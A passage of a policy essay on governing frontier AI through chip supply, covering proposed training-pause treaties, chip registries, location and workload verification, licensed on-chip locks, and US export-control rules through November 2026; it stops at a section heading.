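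An essay in Persuasion calling for an international ban on superintelligence similarly warns that within a few years the resources needed to build it could become too small to monitor. Partial membership is therefore better as a way to gain time than as a permanent solution. MIRI accepts that a pause cannot eliminate the risk until every country is covered.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous projects

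In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a less restrictive treaty, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require audits for training above a fixed level and a pause if a model posed an unacceptable risk, rather than banning all training above that level. The condition applies to training, not to the supply of chips.

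Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it over time. They would test large models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Other auditors would check each developer's security and risk management. If an institute was not convinced a model was safe enough, the government would have to ensure that development stopped. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian systems and, according to the proposal, would need both the United States and China.

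A government would probably find this easier to sign than MIRI's draft, because its developers could continue for as long as they passed the tests. But the government could not know in advance what it was giving up. An order to stop might come just as a model became valuable, and the government would be under great pressure to ignore it. Such disputes are likely because of the limits of current tests, which the paper quotes the British institute as saying cannot certify a system as safe. An institute could therefore block a harmless model if it was cautious, or approve a dangerous one if it was lenient.

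National loyalties could make this worse. Institutes may get full access only to models developed in their own country, so they would need to accept one another's results. An American institute might doubt a favourable Chinese report on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run. This is more intrusive, but neither country would have to trust the other's tests.

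The treaty offers no chips to members and sets no penalty for outsiders. Its authors consider shared benefits and trade the most promising incentives for an agreement, but the treaty includes neither. To check that members comply, they would track chips and require cloud companies to identify their customers. Each government would enforce the rules on itself. Without a reward or a penalty, the treaty depends on governments being frightened enough to keep it, and its authors recognise that this may require a change in how people see the risk.

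A chip offer could be added fairly easily. Suppliers could sell to any country that accepted the audits and stop if it ignored an order to pause. This would be milder than MIRI's bargain, since a buyer would lose its supply for defying a specific finding rather than for wanting to train large models at all. It would also make each finding more contentious, because an institute's judgement about one model could decide whether a whole country got chips.

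Some other proposals would compensate members with a share in a joint laboratory. For example, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which the paper reviews, would allow only an international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A country that gave up its own frontier programme could still take part in the shared one. Scholefield and her co-authors would make no exception for such a laboratory, so their treaty could not offer this reward either.

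### Plans to slow AI in 2026

Calls to slow AI became more common in 2026, but the American proposals below rely on talks and shared concern rather than an offer of chips. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use a meeting planned for September to discuss losing control of AI and how to moderate the pace of development, though it did not expect the meeting to produce a treaty.

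There are two good reasons to keep chips out of the first talks. Gan's model of a pause suggests that sending chips to a follower would make agreement harder, and Congress may soon bar sales of the best chips to China anyway.

MIRI's team suggests a gradual route with a different reward. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then give each other advance notice of large training runs, while other countries could share pooled AI resources instead of paying for their own full programmes. Governments would negotiate a ban on large training runs and test ways to verify it only after these steps. Countries would see some benefit before giving anything up, which could build trust but could also let them take the benefit and refuse the ban.

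Countries that supply chips may use their influence to gain access to AI rather than to limit training. Forethought, a research organisation, considers how middle powers could secure access to American frontier AI by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. They would ask for a share of American AI, but not for a limit on how fast the United States developed it. Forethought admits that the threat is far outside normal politics today. If these countries made such a deal, they would commit themselves to supplying the leading developer and could no longer withhold chips to make it slow down.

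## Can promises be checked and access taken back?

A chip club has to be able to check whether its members keep their promises and withdraw their access to chips when they don't. Each ability is of little use without the other. Satellites might reveal a secret data centre full of chips that the club cannot recall. A cloud company can suspend a customer at once, but it may not know what the customer was computing.

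### What would show that a member had cheated

Each kind of promise leaves different evidence.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and enforce a safety law | A regulator with no staff or powers; large models that developers never reported | Reviewers from other members, journalists, insiders |
| Keep chips where declared | Chips missing from their racks; chips that stop answering location checks | Chipmakers, auditors, customs officers |
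| Keep training under a limit | Long stretches of heavy computing that nobody declared; power use that doesn't fit the declared work | Cloud companies, inspectors on site |
| Test models for safety | Missing test records; a released model that fails tests it supposedly passed | Government institutes, independent testers |

Safety laws are public, so anyone can check whether a country has passed one, but it is harder to judge whether the country enforces it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that European, American and British schemes have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them. An honest regulator could therefore miss a breach, and other countries could not tell whether it had missed the breach or chosen to ignore it.

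Outsiders can repeat safety tests on a model that a company releases, but not on one it keeps secret. Ansari cites research on how a developer could exploit this by training a large model above the regulatory threshold, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller model below the threshold.

Insiders may know about violations that inspectors miss. The US Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would pay 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected to people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A club could offer similar rewards for reports of secret training or faked tests. Informants whose own government was behind the breach would also need somewhere safe to go.

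### Finding out where the chips are

The chip registry in Belfield's plan, with its random audits, would work much like a national register of cars. Owners would report any sale, move or destruction of a chip. Ideally, each chip's identity would be tied to a secret, uncopyable key inside it.

The auditors need to check only a small random sample of chips. If 500 of 10,000 registered chips had gone missing, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the auditors must also choose the day of the inspection, because a smuggler who knows the date can have every chip in place for it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

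New chips are fairly easy to register, because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced ones in 2023. Chips sold before the registry began are harder to register, since their owners would have to report them.

Between visits, a location check can show roughly where a chip is by timing its replies:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
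3. The server measures how long the exchange took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, but a slow reply may only mean a poor connection. To fake a quick reply, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine near the server.

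Ansari reports an estimate that the software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. This version can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to show that it is in a particular declared facility, as MIRI's draft treaty would require.

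Inspectors can check the serial numbers of the chips in a data centre's racks against the registry. They can also take a few chips away and cut them open to look for tampering. Inspection needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit. Electricity records and infrared images can help them find large undeclared sites. Chips are harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material, because chips aren't radioactive.

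### Finding out what the chips are doing

A chip can stay where its owner declared it and still be used to train a forbidden model. Workload verification checks what kind of computing the chips do, and how much.

The simplest evidence is cloud companies' billing records. The number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran determine the most training a customer could have done. By MIRI's figures, for example, 1,000 H100s could reach its 10^24 FLOP limit in 12 days, so a customer who rented them for two days could not have broken the limit with those chips alone.

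Longer rentals need closer inspection. Training has a recognisable pattern of power use, network traffic and memory activity, and software has identified it with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong if few jobs are training. If a provider ran 10,000 large jobs a month, 100 of them AI training, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software detects training when customers disguise their work.

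A customer could also hide a training run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an openly available language model, could in theory be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Under MIRI's draft, developers would need approval only above 10^22 FLOP, so each job would seem to need no approval unless the companies compared records.

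Inspectors could also check the training history. The developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one stretch of training, repeats it on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Chips could also log a digital fingerprint of the model they are training, and a fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to a hidden run. But researchers have not yet proved these methods secure, and nobody has a version that works for frontier training.

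Checking developers' promises risks exposing their trade secrets. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the owner cannot look into, could reduce that risk. It could confirm that a developer ran a certain safety test and got a certain result, without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari reports that it does not yet cover work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

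### What is ready and what is missing

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 methods of checking or enforcement by how close they were to use as of April 2026. Some methods appear at more than one level because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

| Readiness | Checking | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, inspections, recognising training when the provider cooperates | Suspending cloud accounts, export controls, licences based on developers' own reports |
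| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software, checks on customers' identity, recognising disguised training | Limits on cluster size outside the chip, full controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Meters on chips, proof of training history, sealed environments for frontier training | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically | Networking limits built into chips |

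Most of the usable methods for checking promises need a cooperative cloud company or a government that admits inspectors. Methods that would let a distrustful rival confirm a promise without exposing secrets are still missing. Checks could therefore start soon within a club of friendly buyers, but a limit on AI training between the United States and China would need either very intrusive inspections, as MIRI proposes, or hardware that doesn't exist yet.

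That hardware may come too late, even if work on it starts promptly. By an estimate that Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. Ansari expects suppliers to lose much of their leverage over chipmaking between about 2032 and 2036. However, the ratings are one researcher's reading of public work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

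### Location checks in use and in law

Location checking has moved quickly since April. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers takes readings and sends them to an Nvidia service. On the two newest generations of chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool estimates location from signal delay.

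Nvidia's program covers more than 100,000 chips, a fifth of what the planned Abu Dhabi campus would import in a year. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to comply. A smuggler would not install the program, so the smuggled chips would send no signal. That would be a warning sign, but only if Nvidia knew who was supposed to have the chips and was willing to report a customer.

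Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congressional leaders agreed to add it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. They changed the Act very little, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill or released its final text.

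*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is an earlier version from June. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be as simple as regular on-site audits or statements from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, or it could use timed location signals. Commerce could choose to keep a record of each chip's location and user. It could also waive the rules if competition from foreign chips made the rules too burdensome for American companies.

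The same text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a lock that disables a chip outside an approved area, or hardware changes for location checks. The Act would therefore improve checking but add no way to disable a chip after delivery.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so someone cheating could prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports this objection. Rehman also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms had grown from 180 days to a year, and argues that the record of chips should be compulsory because it could later help verify compliance with a treaty.

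The chip industry's trade group raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes his account more believable.

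The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also argues that better detection would allow larger and faster shipments to partners. The June version would require Commerce to consider whether chips with these mechanisms could be exported under looser rules. A country could then get more chips by accepting checks, but they would be checks for smuggling, not for the safety of its AI.

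Governments take time to act even on good evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put the company on its export blacklist about a year later, in November 2026. A club of several governments would probably take even longer.

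### How quickly a cut-off would work

Once the members agree to punish a state, the effect depends on what they have been supplying it. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| What the club supplies | When withholding starts to hurt | How long the benefit lasts after a cut-off | Can the club stop it from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | After some years, when the state needs new production lines | Many years, if the machines keep running | Partly, by refusing parts and servicing |
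| A complete chip factory | As parts and materials run short | Many years, if the state finds substitutes | Partly, by refusing materials, parts and engineers |
| Delivered chips | Within a year or two, as competitors get better ones | A few years | Not reliably with today's AI chips |
| Rented cloud time | At once | It ends at once | Yes, by suspending the account |

Chipmaking equipment is the riskiest thing to share because it lets a state replace its chips as they wear out. In the earlier example of an expelled member, the state's 200,000 useful chips dwindled to nothing within four years. If it also had a factory that made 50,000 similar chips a year, it would still have 200,000 useful chips after four years, and after eight. Those chips would fall behind the club's best, but the state could still use them to train a dangerous model.

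It is also hard to ensure that equipment is used only for its agreed purpose. Supporters of the Match Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, fear that Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and later move them to more advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

Once a machine has been delivered, control over its maintenance is the best remaining source of leverage. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that the version now before Congress would instead require them to get American permission. For a club, requiring permits is more useful than a ban, which leaves officials with nothing more to withhold. They can grant permits while a state keeps its promises and refuse them if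 it stops.

Cloud access is the easiest to withdraw, but governments need the legal power to do so. The American rule of November 2026 mainly controls chip shipments to data centres. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of chips through the cloud, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

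### Chips that need permission to keep working

A licence that expires could make a delivered chip almost as easy to withdraw as a rented one. In the design that CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it works. Ansari's account of related designs fills in the steps:

1. A licensing body signs a digital licence that allows one chip a set amount of computation.
2. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built into it. It also generates a random number for each licence, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
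3. A meter on the chip subtracts each operation from the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

A licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last 30 days on a chip running at 10^15 operations a second. The licensing body could stop the chip by not renewing the licence, so the owner would gain nothing by cutting the chip off from the internet. With a shorter licence, the punishment would take effect sooner, but there would be less time to fix an honest mistake. One design softens the punishment by letting an unlicensed chip run at 1 percent of its normal speed.

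The owner would have physical possession of the chip and could try to break the lock. Another design would therefore put thousands of separate locks on each chip. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small locks leave enough room for defences against known attacks.

How strong the lock must be depends on who wants to break it. Ordinary companies would mostly look for flaws in the software. A well-funded criminal group might recover secret keys by measuring a chip's power use. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari concludes that a breakable lock is good enough if cheating costs companies and criminals more than complying, and if a state that tampers with its chips leaves traces inspectors can find.

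A networking limit would restrict communication between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, while running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips. In one proposal, chips would communicate at full speed only within a small approved group, and at less than 1 gigabyte a second with chips outside it. A country could then use its chips for hospitals and banks but would struggle to combine them for frontier training.

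CNAS treated this as a promising option in 2024, partly because the exporter could update the limits. It looks weaker now because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Such models are far from the frontier, and it is unclear whether this method can work for frontier models. If it can, a limit strict enough to stop frontier training might also severely restrict the legitimate uses that made the chips worth having.

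### Revocable access makes the buyer dependent

The easier it is for the club to withdraw access, the more the buyer depends on whoever can withdraw it. If a state rents its computing power or owns chips with monthly licences, its banks and ministries could lose service within weeks of a quarrel with its supplier. As the test for joining showed, fear of an unjustified cut-off can be enough to keep a state out of the club.

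In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra argues against building such controls into chips. Governments could later use controls meant for dangerous computing to monitor and shut down computing they merely found inconvenient. Chip companies could use them to lock in customers. Other countries could not check whether the United States had kept uncontrolled chips for itself or built in a secret way around the monitoring. Vipra thinks countries must trust each other before they can agree on such controls, and that controls imposed by one country would damage that trust. Imposed controls would also encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, which would eventually make the controls useless.

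CNAS has a good answer to concerns about surveillance. It contrasts the Clipper chip, an American government design with a back door to private data, with the security chip in iPhones, which protects users. A location check can show that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact position or what it is computing. Some designers also want to publish the plans for the security parts so anyone can look for back doors. Buyers would still have to trust that the chips they received matched the plans. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture the most serious threat from a hostile state, and for a buyer, the supplier is the country best placed to add one.

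The objection about unequal power is harder to answer. The June version of the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to apply any of the act's requirements to chips inside the United States. American officials could know where other countries' chips were, but no other country could check on chips in the United States. That imbalance may be acceptable in a law against smuggling, but not in a safety agreement meant to bind everyone.

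In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes replies that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may be worse than controlled chips, because it drives users towards smugglers and foreign providers, where nobody can check what they do. The multilateral body he proposes would also meet Vipra's objection to American control, if the United States agreed to it.

One proposal for sharing control would require every government in a group, or a majority of them, to approve each licence. Nobody has built such a system, and its designers would have to decide what happens to a hospital's chips if the governments don't agree before the licence runs out. If the chips stop, governments with enough votes to block approval could shut them down, but if the chips keep running, those governments could protect an ally that has broken the rules.

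## What have governments demanded in return for chips?

Most examples come from the United States, because US export law covers most advanced chips wherever they are made. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added controls irregularly since October 2022, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From January 2025, US officials also set or proposed terms for countries that are neither close allies nor rivals. Those terms are the best evidence of what a supplier asks for when others badly want its chips.

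The table separates security conditions and safety commitments from commercial and diplomatic conditions. Commercial conditions bring money or investment to the supplier's country, or give its companies priority. Diplomatic conditions reward a government for siding with the United States or working with its officials.

| Measure | Security | Commercial | Diplomatic | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
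| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Guarded data centres, reports on chips | Large American cloud firms keep at least half their AI computing at home | Double quota for governments that align their policies | None, though the rule used the word |
| Agreements with the UAE, May 2025 and July 2026 | Preventing diversion | Matching investment in American AI infrastructure | Military partnership | None |
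| H200 rule for China, January 2026 | Customer checks, no military use | 25% tariff, American buyers first | None | None |
| Draft rule, March 2026 (not adopted) | Monitoring, site visits | Investment in the United States | Government assurances | None reported |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Checks on who rents the chips | Easier terms for American companies | Cooperation with US enforcement | None |

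### The Diffusion Rule's quotas

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. It would have put every country into one of three groups. Eighteen allies could have bought chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have got almost none. In a fact sheet, the White House estimated that every other country would have had a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips through the end of 2027.

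A government could have doubled its quota to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. A company whose data centres met American security standards could have received its own allowance of up to about 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not have counted towards the quota, so it would not have affected most universities and hospitals.

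This was closer in form to a chip club than anything the United States has done since. A government could find out which policies it had to change to get more chips, and how many more it would get. But an embargoed country could not earn a quota whatever it did.

The rule dealt with security far more than safety. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as promising access to buyers willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", the closest any of these measures came to a safety commitment. But the detailed requirements covered guarding data centres, screening staff and customers, and reporting where chips went. Buyers did not have to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and their governments did not have to regulate AI developers.

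The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The licence would have helped to keep such a model from people who might misuse it, but it would not have made the model safer.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners. So nobody knows how many governments would have changed their policies to get another 50,000 chips.

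### What the Gulf states offered

The Trump administration struck its first large bargain that month. Under a framework on AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates, BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips. In return, the UAE reaffirmed that it would make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

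The plan for the Abu Dhabi campus called for 500,000 chips a year, ten times as many as the Diffusion Rule's basic quota would have allowed over three years. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided that they met security and reporting requirements.

These deals suggest that a Gulf state will pay a lot for chips, as the test for joining assumed. They are weaker evidence that it would accept safety rules that cost as much, because the UAE will own what it builds in the United States and may profit from it, while a government that delays a dangerous product at home gets no such return.

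In July 2026 the United States improved the UAE's position again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) promised the country "enhanced favorable treatment" in a new rule. It moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra controls over missile, chemical and biological technology, and into one that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes as generally reserved for close allies and partners.

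The official reasons were mostly military and commercial. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its role in the American military operation Epic Fury, its commitment to effective export controls, and its close commercial ties with the United States. Only the commitment to export controls concerns what the UAE does with technology, and it is a security condition.

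The better status did not open the market to every Emirati buyer. Most still need a licence for advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) sets out who does not:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
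- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days.

After the 270 days, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval to continue. If BIS does nothing, their authorisation expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). This pressures the two Emirati firms to accept closer American control, a much more intrusive demand than a law on testing AI models would be.

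A chip club could copy the expiry date on approvals, which lets the supplier stop new deliveries once an approval lapses without having to prove a breach, although chips already in the country keep running. The club could not copy the application process for other Emirati companies, which National Law Review calls undefined. BIS will weigh American security and foreign policy interests along with the applicant's compliance record, but a company that wanted to qualify would not know how good its record had to be.

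### H200 chips for China

In January 2026, the US also offered China a way to get some advanced chips. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had by default refused licences for advanced chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of them, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

The easier review covers only chips that leave from the United States, as Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues (2026), in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, explain. Since most such chips come from factories in Taiwan, they have to take a detour:

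1. The exporter brings the chips into the United States and pays a 25 percent tariff on them.
2. An independent American laboratory tests each shipment.
3. BIS decides whether to license the sale to the Chinese customer.
4. The chips go to China.

The tariff carries out a deal President Trump announced in December 2025 to allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

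The laboratory test checks only the chip's performance. Nobody examines the AI models that the Chinese customer later trains.

Several other conditions protect American buyers. The text in the Federal Register bars sales that would delay orders from customers in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. That ceiling will stop rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

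The security conditions apply to the buyer. The chips must not go to military users, and the company that receives them must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

None of these terms requires anything of the Chinese government, and none ties China's access to chips to whether it regulates AI developers. The United States used its offer to China to raise money and protect its own supply, when it could have asked for talks on safety or information about large training runs. It is unclear whether China would have agreed.

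The tariff also gives the US government a financial reason to approve chip sales, whereas tariff revenue in Nordhaus's club gives members a selfish reason to penalise outsiders. If the government came to rely on revenue from chip sales, it would find it harder to cut off a buyer for breaking a promise.

The sums so far are probably modest. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the H200 shipments as limited but gives no count. Shipments this limited show little about how well the customer checks would work at scale.

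### A draft that tied conditions to quantity

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft American rule that would have asked more of a buyer the more chips it wanted.

| Size of purchase | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Monitoring, and software to stop the chips from joining a larger cluster, in return for an exemption |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
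| Up to 200,000 | Site visits as well |
| More than 200,000 | Investment in the United States or security guarantees |

A sliding scale would suit a chip club. A university with 500 chips poses little danger and could not afford an inspection regime, while a state that wants 200,000 can easily pay for one. The scale also involves the buyer's government from 1,000 chips, far fewer than a leading developer would need.

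The software for small buyers comes close to a training limit, because a buyer who could not connect their chips to others would struggle to train a model near the frontier. The draft was presumably meant to stop smugglers from building a large cluster out of many small orders. Still, officials were willing to consider restricting how foreign buyers connect their chips, which is a larger step towards governing AI development than checking who the customers are.

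It was also ambitious technically, since by Ansari's ratings even the simplest limits on cluster size still need engineering.

The Commerce Department did not adopt the scale. The rule it issued in November sorts buyers by country and by who uses their computing power, and does not require assurances from any government in return for a set number of chips.

### The November 2026 rule

American restrictions had long depended on who owns a buyer as well as where it is. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world. After the Diffusion Rule was abandoned, some companies were unsure whether this still covered foreign subsidiaries, and guidance in May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But Chinese companies could still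 rent the same chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was meant to close that gap. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave data centres 90 days to obtain a licence if they already rented a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or posts, as in online shops and social media, because BIS sees no comparable threat in it.

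The stated worry is that advanced models could help an adversary design weapons of mass destruction or run cyberattacks, and people who propose safety standards worry about the same capabilities. The rule addresses them by limiting who may benefit from the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, even chips for a data centre with no Chinese customers can need a licence if the supplier has reason to know that another customer there trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. That check covers who gets the models but doesn't require anyone to test them.

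#### How a country gets on the list, or off it

The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places where most buyers need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in China. The requirement now covers about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

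A government can improve its standing by tightening export controls and helping more with enforcement, but the rule doesn't specify a score that would take a country off the list.

The penalties for a government that does badly are clearer. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or sanctions on the companies involved. Import restrictions are close to Nordhaus's tariff. The United States is thus prepared, at least on paper, to restrict a country's trade because its government failed to police AI chips. A safety club would need to make the same threat against governments that break their safety commitments.

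Two groups of buyers get easier treatment. According to National Law Review, companies with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence in the five countries if the supplier files monthly reports on what it shipped, where and to whom. A Malaysian cloud company that serves local banks therefore has to apply for a licence that an American-owned competitor doesn't need. The second group is buyers in the UAE. Those on the approved list still need no licence, and Legal 500 reports that the rest can expect approval unless there is a reason to refuse.

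Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rules for factories, according to Holland & Knight, so those without separate approval faced immediate disruption.

#### How buyers responded

Singapore asked for better terms and did not announce a rival source of chips. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said the government would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and was discussing the rule's scope with American officials. A state with poor alternatives would behave this way, but one day after the rule came out, it was too early to judge whether that explained Singapore's response.

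Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that American investigators had done little to help with its inquiries into suspected chip fraud, despite repeated requests. BIS now judges Singapore partly on its cooperation with American enforcement, but Singapore has no similar way to judge the United States.

Malaysia went further. The week before the rule appeared, its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia was under heavy scrutiny over smuggling at the time, so American pressure probably played a part. Both figures would also help inspectors look for undeclared training, which makes this the clearest case of a security demand producing information that a safety agreement could use.

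#### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS may not have the authority to control rented computing in this way. It used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant that power. If a court struck down that part of the rule, outsiders could rent computing again, and exclusion would be much less effective.

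The government was divided as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Licensing agencies rarely say that other departments wrote their rules. The Tech Portal notes that Nvidia had lobbied against the controls. A safety condition would meet at least as much opposition, since the same companies would lose sales and it would offer less to officials concerned mainly with China.

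The rule also repealed what was left of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights and a scheme for approving trusted data centres in advance. Losing the scheme matters more for a club than losing the control on weights, because advance approval lets a buyer meet a set of requirements once and then order chips freely. That is simpler and more predictable than having every application judged separately.

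### Two programmes that look more like clubs

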